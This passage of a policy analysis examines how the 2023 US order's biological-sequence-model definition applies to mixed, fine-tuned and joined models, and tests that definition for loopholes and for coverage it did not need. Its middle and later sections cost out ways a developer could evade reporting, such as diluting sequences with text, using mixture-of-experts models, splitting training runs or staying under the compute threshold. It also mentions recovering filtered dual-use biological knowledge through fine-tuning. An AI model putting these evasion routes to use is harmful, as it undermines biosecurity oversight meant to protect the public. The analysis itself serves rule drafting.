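| With research papers | 71% | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| With structures as well | 56% | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| With small molecules as well | 45% | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| With materials as well | 38% | 3.1 × 10^23 |

All five designs use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on sequences, which alone exceeds the threshold. The majority test covers only the first three. In the last design, no single kind of data reaches half of the total, although all the data is scientific and most of it concerns molecules.

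The largest-part reading would cover all five, because the trillion sequence tokens outnumber the tokens in each added block. But this depends on counting the additions as four separate kinds of data. If they are grouped together as "other scientific data", they total 1.6 trillion tokens, which is more than the sequences.

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake by counting each type of sequence separately. The order puts protein, DNA and RNA in a single category, so their shares are added together. A model trained on 25% protein, 20% DNA, 10% RNA, 25% papers and 20% small molecules passes the data test because sequences make up 55% of its data, even though no single type is a majority.

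Moldwin and Shehu list the Regression Transformer, a model that generates both small molecules and proteins. Chemical strings do not count as biological sequence data, so biological sequences could make up well under half of such a model's training data even if it trained only on strings.

For some newer systems, even listing the training data is hard. Cai and colleagues describe models such as ChatNT and BioReason, in which a biological model computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and feeds these embeddings into a language model. The language model may therefore never receive the DNA letters. The letters still enter the combined system during training, however, and should count once each time they do. Otherwise a developer could reduce the sequence share to zero by converting the sequences to numbers before the language model receives them.

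### Whether a biological rule should leave mixed models alone

There is a good argument for accepting that broad science models fall outside the definition. Most people who use a model for physics, materials and chemistry are not working on pathogens, and a low threshold would subject their tools to reporting because biological sequences are one part of the training data. The order's general threshold would still cover the largest of these models. A model that spreads its parameters across several fields may also be worse at biology than a specialist model trained on the same sequences. NatureLM's uneven results in VibeProteinBench are consistent with this.

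Some biosecurity specialists also want the government to focus on only a few models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* argues that some biological models merit federal evaluation alongside the most advanced general ones, but that the number is currently "very small". Its leading example is Evo 2, a DNA model that doesn't mix sequences with other data and was trained with 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice as much as the largest ESM3.

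Adding other data probably doesn't weaken a model's biological ability when that data describes the same molecules. Hayes compared the smallest ESM3 with a 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which was trained only on sequences. On a standard test of predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein, ESM3 scored 0.76 and ESM-2 scored 0.75, but ESM3 had used about 27 times less compute in pretraining. Hayes attributes this efficiency to training on several kinds of data. ESM3 had some advantage on this test, because contacts are part of a protein's structure and it was trained on structures. Still, adding structures and annotations lowered the share of sequences in its training data without any sign of making it weaker at this task.

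No comparable evidence suggests that data on alloys or crystals makes a model better at designing proteins. It therefore seems reasonable for a biological rule to exclude Intern-S1, unless tests reveal dangerous biological abilities, but much less reasonable to exclude ESM3 because its developer added more information about each protein. A drafter could avoid excluding ESM3 by leaving structures and annotations of biological molecules out of the total when calculating the share. ESM3's share would then be 100%, however its tracks are counted. The share for the invented model with all five kinds of data would rise only from 38% to 45%, so that model would still fall outside a majority test.

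## General models fine-tuned on sequences

Developers make some biological models by taking a general language model, already trained on trillions of words, and fine-tuning it on protein or gene data. Ordinary text may still make up over 99% of the model's total training data, even if people use it only for biology. How the 2023 order applies to such a model depends on whether "trained" includes the earlier training on text.

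### Which training counts

An assessor could read "trained" as covering every token a model has been trained on, including in any training by another company, or as covering only the last stage of training. If the compute test and the sequence-share test don't have to apply to the same training, an assessor could also measure compute over the model's whole training history and sequence share over the last stage alone.

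Suppose a developer takes a general model with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and fine-tunes it on 50 billion protein tokens. The usual formula gives:

Pretraining: 6 × 8 × 10^9 parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 × 10^9 parameters × 5 × 10^10 tokens = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

| Reading | Sequence share | Compute (FLOP) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
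| Whole history | 0.3% | 7.2 × 10^23 | No, the share is too low |
| Last stage | 100% | 2.4 × 10^21 | No, the compute is too low |
| Split | 100% | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

Only the split reading covers this model, and the order's wording weighs against that reading, as it does for NatureLM. The split reading would also cover some very small projects. If a laboratory fine-tuned the same general model on 5,000 proteins of 300 amino acids each, the fine-tuning would take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly ten minutes on one A100 chip at 40% of its peak rate. Under the split reading, the resulting model would have a 100% sequence share and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

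The split reading still has some merit. A fine-tuned model's abilities depend partly on its earlier training, so its total compute may predict them better than the compute of a short final stage. But a regulator who wants that result should write it into the rule.

Of the other two readings, counting a model's whole training history is better than counting only the last stage. The order doesn't limit "trained" to any stage, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal counted both pretraining and fine-tuning. The last-stage reading also requires a definition of a stage, which the order lacks. Even xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model that clearly met the 2023 definition, was trained in more than one stage. According to Epoch AI, its developers first trained it on a broad collection that included the metagenomic sequences, then on a smaller set with fewer near-duplicates and more high-quality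 proteins. If only the second stage counted, the model's compute would be lower than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and telling whether it passed the threshold would require knowing how the developers divided the run. A developer could also split a protein run of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP into three equal stages and stay under the threshold in each.

Outsiders often can't tell when sequences entered a model's training. In Tu's test, a clear gap between real and shuffled proteins first appeared with Claude Opus 4.7, at about 9 percentage points, but the test can't show whether Anthropic added sequences during pretraining or afterwards.

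The main weakness of the whole-history reading is that it can exempt a model with a lot of biological training if the general stage was long enough. The invented model would remain exempt even though it processed 50 billion protein tokens, about 17 times as many sequence tokens as Galactica.

### When fine-tuning alone reaches the threshold

Larger models need fewer tokens for the last stage to reach 10^23 FLOP. The figures in the table are for dense models in which training updates every parameter.

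| Parameters | Protein tokens needed in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 27 billion | 620 billion |
| 70 billion | 240 billion |
| 400 billion | 42 billion |

To pass the threshold, the 8-billion-parameter model would need to be fine-tuned on more tokens than all known proteins contain, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 1.4 trillion. A model with 400 billion parameters would pass with the 50 billion tokens in the example. The choice between the whole-history and last-stage readings therefore matters mainly for large general models. Under the whole-history reading, a model pretrained on 15 trillion text tokens would need 15 trillion protein tokens for proteins to make up half its training data, or almost eleven passes through every known protein.

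Many developers reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of new ones. The software still runs the whole model and passes the errors back through it, but it skips calculating corrections to the frozen parameters, which cuts the work from six operations per parameter per token to about four. Fine-tuning the invented model this way would take about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

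### Llama-molinst-protein-7b

Researchers at Zhejiang University fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B to answer questions about proteins and design new ones. *Mol-Instructions* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data, which includes 505,000 protein instructions in five categories. Each entry consists of an instruction, an input and the expected output. In a design task, for example, the instruction lists the properties a protein should have, and the output is its sequence. Most of the proteins come from the curated part of UniProtKB, and the researchers removed close relatives by grouping sequences that were at least 90% similar.

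If an average entry had 600 tokens, fine-tuning for one pass through the protein instructions would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the order's threshold. It is unclear whether amino acid letters make up most of those tokens, because the entries also contain a lot of English.

Epoch AI concluded that the model was not primarily trained on biological sequence data, which implies a whole-history reading. The other readings lead to the same result. Meta used about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train LLaMA-7B on about 1 trillion tokens, so the model is below the threshold even under the split reading.

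In 2023, Fang and colleagues found that their instructions improved language models' performance on biomolecular tasks, but wrote that such models were still less proficient with the "languages" of molecules than with human language. The results of the newest general models suggest that this gap has narrowed considerably for proteins.

### GPT-4b micro

GPT-4b micro is a harder case because OpenAI has disclosed what kind of data it used but not how much. *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes it as a protein-engineering model built from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it further on a dataset "composed mostly of protein sequences", along with biological text and structures converted into tokens. Many examples also included related sequences or groups of interacting proteins, and these extra sequences count as sequence data.

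OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences used the model to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro. For one of the proteins, SOX2, over 30% of the designs in the screen switched on key stem-cell markers better than the natural protein did, even though they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. Success rates in traditional screens are typically below 10%. For the other, KLF4, the rate was almost 50%. The redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much expression of stem-cell markers as the natural ones. The announcement doesn't compare GPT-4b micro with the model it started from, so the contribution of the protein training is unknown.

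On the last-stage reading, GPT-4b micro appears to pass the data test, since "mostly" means much the same as "primarily". Its result on the compute test is unknown, because the announcement gives no parameter count, token count or compute for either stage. On the whole-history reading, it probably falls outside the definition, because a smaller GPT-4o would normally have been trained on trillions of tokens of text and other general data.

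OpenAI dates the laboratory finding to early 2025, and the order was in force until January 20, 2025, so much of the model's training probably took place under the order. If the last stage used more than 10^23 FLOP, whether OpenAI had to report the model under the biological clause could have depended on the meaning of "trained".

### C2S-Scale

C2S-Scale is a family of models from Yale University and Google that treats gene expression as text. Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, explain the method:

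1. Software ranks the genes in a cell from most to least active.
2. It writes out their names in that order, separated by spaces, to make a "cell sentence".
3. A language model trains on these sentences along with paper abstracts, cell types and other descriptions.

*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) announced the release of the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma 2. The family matched or beat specialised models at tasks such as identifying cell types, and beat GPT-4o and Gemini at describing groups of cells in words.

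The strict reading of "biological sequence data" excludes cell sentences, just as it excludes Geneformer's ranked gene lists. C2S-Scale therefore uses almost no sequence data at any stage of training, so it falls outside the definition on all three readings of "trained".

A regulator who counted gene expression as sequence data would have trouble estimating the compute. Rizvi and colleagues put the corpus at over 1 billion tokens from more than 50 million cells. That is about 20 tokens per cell, but a cell's list can contain a thousand gene names, so the figure probably doesn't count every token processed. If it did, training the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The corpus has 150 million training examples, and the models accept up to 8,192 tokens at a time. If every example were that long, one pass would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the threshold.

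C2S-Scale also shows that identifying the "last stage" of training can depend on terminology. Rizvi and colleagues call the training on 50 million cells "pre-training" and reserve "fine-tuning" for later training on particular tasks. The van Dijk Lab's model card, *C2S-Scale-Gemma-2-27B*, describes training on 57 million cells from over 800 datasets as fine-tuning. For some tasks, the developers added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from scores. A last-stage reading could point to any of these three stages, depending on the model version and whose terms are used.

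### GPT-Rosalind

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life-science version of its frontier models. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in a research benchmark. In a test with unpublished RNA sequences, the model's best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting function and around the 84th at generating sequences. Only approved organisations can use the model.

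A later update to GPT‑Rosalind showed mostly small gains over GPT-5.5, the general model of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) reports scores of 21.6% against 20.4% on genomics problems, 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, and 63.2% against 55.8% on assistance with laboratory protocols. OpenAI designed these tests itself.

Neither announcement gives the parameter count, the training compute or whether the specialised training included any sequence databases. GPT-Rosalind's gains could come from biological text, practice with scientific software or sequence data. Sequences almost certainly make up less than half of all the data it was trained on, but they could make up any share of the data in its last training stage. If the underlying model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, the order's general threshold would have covered it regardless of its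 share of sequence data.

The table assumes the strict reading of sequence data.

| Model | Whole history | Last stage | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 8-billion-parameter model | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-molinst-protein-7b | No | No | No |
| GPT-4b micro | Probably not | Undetermined | Probably |
| C2S-Scale, 27 billion parameters | No | No | No |
| GPT-Rosalind, biological clause only | Almost certainly not | Undetermined | Undetermined |

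### Sequence models later trained on text

Some developers might instead train a model on sequences first and text second. Suppose a company trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion protein tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains the model on 100 billion tokens of English so that users can give it instructions in words.

On the whole-history reading, sequences are still 91% of the data and the total compute is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the definition covers the finished model. The last-stage and split readings both take the sequence share from the last stage, where it is zero, so they exempt the model. That would be perverse, because the text stage added only a tenth to the compute and probably made the model easier to use. Under the whole-history reading, the company would need to train on at least 1 trillion tokens of text to bring sequences down to half the data,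 which would double the training compute.

Under the whole-history reading, ESMFold also counts as a sequence model for the data test, because it builds on ESM-2, which was trained on protein sequences. This holds even though ESMFold was later trained to predict atomic coordinates.

### Joined models

A developer can also connect a sequence model to a language model without merging them, as in ChatNT. A small connecting layer converts the sequence model's embeddings into a form the language model can use.

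Training the connecting layer takes little compute. For example, connecting a frozen protein model with 15 billion parameters to a frozen language model with 8 billion, using 1 billion protein tokens, takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The protein model only runs forwards, which takes two operations per parameter per token. The language model takes about four, because training also propagates errors back through it to reach the connecting layer.

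Now suppose the protein model was originally trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, and the language model on 15 trillion tokens. On its own, the protein model meets the definition. If an assessor combines the two training histories, the total rises to 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the joined system does not meet the definition because only 7% of its training tokens are sequence data.

Connecting a protein model to a general model removes nothing from the protein model, and anyone with the files could separate the two. An assessor should therefore classify each component first and treat the system as containing a covered model if any component qualifies. Combined figures are worth calculating when the developer updates both models together, since the models may no longer work separately. But the combined figures should not cancel a reporting duty that already applied to a component.

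### Who would have to report

The order placed its reporting duty on companies that develop a covered model. When a modifier's training brings a model within the definition, the modifier should report it. The base developer may not know that the modified version exists, and its own model may have been exempt.

Under the whole-history reading, further training would take a model over the 10^23 FLOP threshold mostly when the base model was already trained largely on sequences. For example, one company might release a protein model trained with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and another might train it with 2 × 10^22 FLOP more. The second company's model would be above the threshold, although neither company used 10^23 FLOP itself. The second company can work this out only if the first has published its compute and token counts, so a rule of this kind should require base developers to give those figures to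 modifiers.

The European Union has a simpler test. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, anyone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented 8-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used for the protein fine-tuning.

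It is also unclear whether a university would have had to report a model that met the definition, because the order refers to "companies." University researchers fine-tuned Llama-molinst-protein-7b and helped develop C2S-Scale.

### How much fine-tuning changes biological ability

A small amount of fine-tuning can matter if it supplies something that pretraining left out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reviews experiments with Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded a sensitive category of data. The exclusion made the model worse at tasks in that area, and fine-tuning on the missing data improved its predictions for examples it had not trained on. This suggests that the content of a fine-tuning dataset can matter more than its size, though better predictions don't establish that a model can design anything that works.

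Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may persist in biological models after developers filter their training data, and that common techniques can recover it.

Filtering seems to have held up better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose developers had removed text on dual-use biology before pretraining. The models kept their general abilities and stayed weak on the filtered subject through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore that knowledge. According to the University of Oxford (2025), which did the research with EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the models had no basis for acquiring the dangerous abilities. That conclusion is a little strong for the evidence, because a determined developer could use far more data. The invented example of protein fine-tuning uses 50 billion tokens, about 170 times as many as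 the longest test.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Facts about a subject may be fairly easy to remove from text, whereas a sequence model might infer some of what is missing from related sequences that remain. In either case, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 300 million tokens would take only about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. A rule with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for the last stage of training would miss the changes this produces.

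It is less clear how much of a specialised model's ability comes from its general pretraining. Rizvi and colleagues found that C2S-Scale improved steadily as its size increased from 410 million to 27 billion parameters, which gives some support to counting a model's total compute. But the family uses two kinds of base model, Pythia and Gemma 2, so the larger versions may also have benefited from better pretraining.

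Some general models can now design proteins even though their developers have not announced a biological version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports that GPT-6 models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Tu had found no sign of large-scale training on sequences in GPT-6 Astra or the GPT-6.2 models. His test can miss such training, but together the results suggest that a general model may be able to do some protein design without a fine-tuning stage that an assessor could examine.

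## Testing a definition for loopholes and needless coverage

Before adopting a definition, a drafter can find many of its faults by applying it to a list of real and invented models. A loophole exempts a model that poses the risk the rule is meant to address. Needless coverage applies the rule to a model or tool that doesn't pose that risk. Fixing one often makes the other worse. For example, lowering the compute threshold closes some loopholes but covers more university projects.

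### Accidental escape and deliberate avoidance

Some models fall outside a definition even though nobody tried to avoid it. To identify them, a drafter can ask whether the developer would have built the same model without the rule. Meta released Galactica in 2022, a year before the order, so its low share of sequence data cannot have been a response to the order. Accidental gaps like this suggest that the definition measures the wrong thing. Developers can deliberately avoid a definition when they can easily change the measured quantity without weakening the model.

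The order's definition unintentionally excludes RFdiffusion, which designs protein backbones, because of both its training data and its compute. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, puts its training compute at 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the order's threshold, and AlphaFold 3's at 1.38 × 10^23, just above it. He argues that designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting structures. His figure for AlphaFold 3 is a little higher than Epoch AI's trend data imply for the leading specialised models. If his figure is right, AlphaFold 3 is one of the few models whose status under the order depended on whether alignments count as sequences.

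Small models can also be among the best at a particular task. Rivera notes that GEMME, a model with a handful of parameters, ranked tenth of 72 on a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, ahead of some much larger protein language models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the non-profit security organisation NTI, finds that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. Compute is a better guide to capability when models share a design, as the three sizes of ESM3 do.

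### Diluting sequences with text

Take again a company that trains a dense model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion protein tokens, using 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It could escape the reporting duty by adding 1.01 trillion tokens of ordinary text:

Sequence share: 1 ÷ (1 + 1.01) = 49.8%

Total compute: 6 × 2 × 10^10 parameters × 2.01 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The model still trains on every protein and uses the same compute to do so, but sequences no longer make up most of its training data. The text could come from a free web archive, so the main expense is the additional 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP needed to train on it.

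The table shows estimates of that expense. The hourly prices are assumptions because rental rates vary widely between contracts. The first row uses the training speed of xTrimoPGLM-100B, whose training took about 3 million chip-hours for 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The third row uses the H100, a newer Nvidia chip with about three times the A100's peak speed.

| Chip and efficiency | Extra chip-hours | Assumed price per hour | Extra cost |
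|---|---|---|---|
| A100, at xTrimoPGLM-100B's pace | 607,000 | $1.50 | $910,000 |
| A100, at 40% of peak | 270,000 | $1.50 | $405,000 |
| H100, at 40% of peak | 85,000 | $3.00 | $255,000 |

The company would therefore pay between $250,000 and $1 million, plus the cost of a longer run. The cost rises in proportion to the amount of sequence training. Dilution stops working only when the total passes 10^26 FLOP, so a company could use almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP on sequences without having to report.

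A lower percentage in the rule makes dilution more expensive. To escape a rule that applies at share s, the developer of a sequence-only dense model must add about (1 − s) ÷ s times its original compute. That is one times the original compute at 50%, three times at 25%, and nine times at 10%. Under the H100 assumptions, escaping a 10% rule would cost this company about $2.3 million. But a 10% rule would also cover some general language models whose developers added protein databases for ordinary reasons.

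A company could dilute its training data more cheaply with a mixture-of-experts model than with a dense one. If the model sent protein tokens through 20 billion parameters and text tokens through only 1 billion, adding enough text to bring sequences below half of the tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $13,000 of H100 time. Sequences would still account for 95% of the compute, so a rule could close this loophole by covering a model when sequences exceed half of either its tokens or its compute.

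The company could also shorten the run to 825 billion tokens, which would take 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP and save money. Developers can avoid any compute threshold by training less. A model slightly above the threshold would need only a small cut, but xTrimoPGLM-100B would have needed to cut five-sixths of its training.

### Whether avoiding a report is worth the cost

The 2023 order required reports but did not forbid companies to train or release anything. In its 2024 Federal Register proposal, Commerce estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. At an assumed $100 an hour, the average per company would be 333 hours, or about $33,000, if there were 15 companies, and 1,000 hours, or $100,000, if there were five. These figures are for the general survey, not the biological one.

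A company would be foolish to spend $255,000 on unwanted text just to avoid paperwork, but the $13,000 method would be worth considering even for that reason alone. The company might also want to avoid a report to protect its secrets, or because it fears that reporting would lead to stricter rules. The proposal included a promise of confidential treatment, which weakens the concern about secrecy but not the fear of stricter rules.

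A company's incentive to avoid the definition depends heavily on what the rule requires. If a rule required a licence before release, and the licence took six months, even $910,000 could be a small price for a company selling a drug-design model. A drafter who copies the 2023 order's wording into a stricter law should therefore expect much more avoidance than the order gave companies reason for.

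A rule could disregard data added mainly to lower the share of sequence data, but a regulator would struggle to prove why a developer added it. Text, for example, has an obvious use in a biological model because it lets people give instructions in words.

### Splitting the work among several models

The 2023 definition applies to one model at a time. A company could train three protein models, one each on bacterial, plant and animal proteins, with 20 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens per model. Each run would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so none would be reportable, even though together they would take 1.8 × 10^23.

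Splitting the data requires no extra compute, but it may produce worse models because each learns from less varied data. Epoch AI notes that adding large metagenomic collections to high-quality protein data improved AlphaFold's performance. A developer who wants a strong general protein model therefore has a technical reason not to split the data.

Researchers more often divide the work because different tools are good at different jobs. A designer may use RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold in turn, for example, without trying to avoid the definition. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, a 2024 submission from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, warns that models which pass a safety evaluation separately may pose a threat in combination, and recommends evaluations that compare the combined risk with the individual ones.

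People can use some model outputs without running a model. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026), Biohub's May 2026 release also includes an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins and 1.1 billion predicted structures. The atlas is a database with no training compute of its own, so a sequence-data definition does not cover it.

A rule could add up the sequence compute of all models that one developer trains for use together. This would cover the three protein models, but not a backbone designer from one university that a user combines with a sequence designer from another, because no single developer trained both.

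### Language models that call biological tools

A general language model can now operate specialist software for its user. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead described how such a model could interpret a plain-language request, choose and program a biological tool, and explain the result. At the time, he thought these systems were not mature enough to empower a novice.

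The evidence has since become stronger for computer-based tasks. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a benchmark in which every language-model agent tested beat the median human expert on tasks that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of language-model agents that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Software that lets a model plan and call tools can make it more capable and can enable help that the model would otherwise refuse. The physical work is still a substantial barrier. In a trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks.

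A sequence-data definition will usually miss a language model that calls a biological tool. The language model has a low sequence share, and the tool may have been trained with far less than 10^23 FLOP. As with joined models, adding the two training histories together doesn't help. NTI reports that a growing number of companies sell biological design services through web interfaces, which hide the weights and data. An outsider may not know which models such a service uses, let alone their sequence shares.

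Most of these systems fall outside the definition by accident, since calling a good existing tool is easier than training a language model to replace it. A drafter who wants to cover them needs a rule about what a system can do or who can use it, because no threshold based on the percentage of training data will cover them.

### Whether any developer avoided the 2023 rule

No public evidence shows that a developer diluted its data, split a model or stopped short of 10^23 FLOP to avoid the order. In the best-known case, EvolutionaryScale instead used more than ten times the threshold to train the largest ESM3 model. The team wrote in its announcement, now on Biohub's *ESM3* page, that it believed this was the most compute ever applied to a biological model. Evo 2's developers used about 22 times the threshold and released the model a month after the order was revoked, but they probably did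 much of the training while the order was in force.

Villalobos and Atanasov found a marked slowdown in the growth of biological models, but it began after 2021, two years before the order, so the order can't have started it.

The lack of evidence that developers avoided the rule is only mildly reassuring. The order lasted less than fifteen months, few developers were near the threshold, and Commerce apparently never sent out the biological survey. A company that avoided the rule would also have had little reason to disclose it. A regulator enforcing a similar rule could look for an unusual cluster of models just below the compute threshold, or with sequences making up just under half of their training data. Such a cluster would suggest avoidance but wouldn't prove it in any one case.

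### Coverage without a compute floor

The 2023 definition is narrow mainly because of its compute threshold. Epoch AI's early 2024 dataset gives a rough idea of how coverage would change at lower thresholds.

| Compute floor | Models in the dataset at or above it |
|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100 |
| 10^22 FLOP | Just over a dozen |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 biological sequence model |

The first figure slightly overestimates coverage because the dataset includes structure predictors and a few language models trained mostly on text. Most of the models, however, were trained only on biological sequences.

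The field is much larger now. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a dataset of 480 models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and Epoch AI's 2026 database has 1,196 models. These counts overlap and use different definitions, so they can't be added together. They also include many models trained mainly on structures or chemical data. Without a compute floor, a majority test would probably cover hundreds of models but leave out some in each collection.

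Many of the models it did cover would be ordinary research tools:

- Genome assembly programs join the short stretches of DNA that sequencing machines read, and some use models trained on DNA to correct errors.
- Gene annotation tools find genes and the regions that control them. DNABERT and HyenaDNA, for instance, can locate promoters, where cells start copying a gene into RNA.
- Crop models learn from plant genomes and help breeders find useful variants.
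- Vaccine tools predict how changes to a viral protein affect its stability or its recognition by the immune system.

Suppose a graduate student trains a model with 10 million parameters to find splice sites, the points where cells cut and rejoin RNA. The model makes ten passes through the human genome, which is about 3 billion letters long. At one token per letter, this takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about four hours on one A100 at 40% of its peak rate. All of the training data is biological sequence, so without a compute floor the student's university might have to file a report.

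Even simple statistical models might count as AI models. Commerce's proposal defined an AI model as a component that implements AI technology and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". Pfam represents each of its more than 20,000 protein families with a statistical model built from aligned sequences. A regulator would be unlikely to demand a separate report for each one, but drafters shouldn't have to rely on that.

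Sequence databases hold mostly harmless material, so a rule based only on the share of biological sequences in a model's training data would probably cover mostly harmless work. Only about 2% of UniProtKB's entries are viral, and Epoch AI found that 97% come from cellular organisms. A few of those organisms are also dangerous, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax and the castor bean plant, which makes the toxin ricin.

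A floor reduces needless coverage but does not remove it. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion letters of plant DNA would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model would meet the 2023 definition even though its training data included no human pathogens. Another developer could fine-tune it on viruses, which is a reasonable basis for asking for a short report but a weak one for restricting the model's release.

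The floor also exempts some small projects that deserve more attention than the plant model. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used data from 110 human-infecting viruses to give Evo 2 a modest ability in the area its developers had tried to exclude. Without the floor, the definition would cover such a project, but it would also cover the student's splice-site finder, because the two can't be distinguished by compute or sequence share.

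### The burden on universities and open release

Academic groups build many of the leading biological tools and usually release them openly. In the survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5% of the 57 tools assessed in detail had at least one open-source component. Organizations that represent researchers worry that biosecurity rules would make this work too expensive or force developers to keep their models private.

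Rivera, writing for the EBRC, gives the most detailed account of the drawbacks of managed access, in which a developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use it. Most academic groups can't afford the servers, and they would probably get no extra money or staff to build and maintain the service. Users could also no longer fine-tune the model or build on its code. Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for current biological design tools.

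Researchers can react strongly to restrictions on access to a model, as they did with AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind first offered it only through a service that limited users to 10 submissions a day. According to EBRC, many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review and went against open science. DeepMind later released code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights.

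These are good arguments against compulsory managed access, but they are much weaker against a duty to report. The order asked how developers protected their weights, and a university that had published its weights could have said so. Few universities would have had to report anything. Halstead counted three public models above 10^23 FLOP: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Galactica fails the data test, and xTrimoPGLM-100B came from China, which leaves ESM3, a company's model.

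The reply is weaker for a university that does cross the threshold. The order left the meaning of "company" uncertain, and Commerce's proposal would have defined it to include non-profit groups, possibly including academic institutions and research centres. A covered organisation would have had to notify Commerce each quarter, answer questions within 30 days, and clarify its answers within seven days. After its last reportable activity, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. A technology company can give this work to its legal department, but at a university the postdoctoral researcher who trained the model may leave before the reporting ends.

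At 333 hours per developer, reporting on the one qualifying model in Epoch AI's early-2024 dataset would take one person about two months each year. Reporting on 100 models would take about 33,000 hours. The burden therefore stays light only if drafters keep the floor, and raise it if falling computing costs bring ordinary academic projects above it. They could also give universities a shorter form and a single annual deadline.

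### An earlier rule on DNA design software

Commerce faced a similar drafting problem in 2021, when it placed export controls on some of the software used to make synthetic DNA. The final rule in the Federal Register (2021) created a control category called ECCN 2D352. It covers software that meets two tests:

1. Its makers designed it for certain automated machines that build DNA or RNA, which were already under export control.
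2. It is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

The rule carried out a decision by the Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. Exporters need a licence for many destinations, but generally not for other members of the group.

One commenter objected that "capable of" was too broad because software might have an ability that is unrelated to its main purpose and that an exporter might not know about. Commerce replied that covering only software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would be "far too narrow" and would leave out programs that someone could exploit for weapons. Anyone writing a sequence-data definition faces the same choice between capability and intended purpose, because few developers build a model to cause harm.

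The US Commerce Department avoided much needless coverage by limiting its rule to software that operates a listed machine. Most gene annotation programs are exempt because they don't operate a DNA synthesiser. Sidley's *US Department of Commerce Expands Controls on Biotech Software in Final Rule* (2021) describes the rule as narrowly tailored and likely to affect mainly research institutes and life-science companies.

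The same limit creates a loophole. A protein design model such as ProGen generates new sequences, but it appears to fail the first test because its developers did not design it for a synthesiser. A separate program that only sends finished sequences to the machine may fail the second test because it designs nothing. On this reading, a laboratory could use two uncontrolled programs together to do what a controlled program does. It could similarly combine several AI models that each fall outside the 2023 definition.

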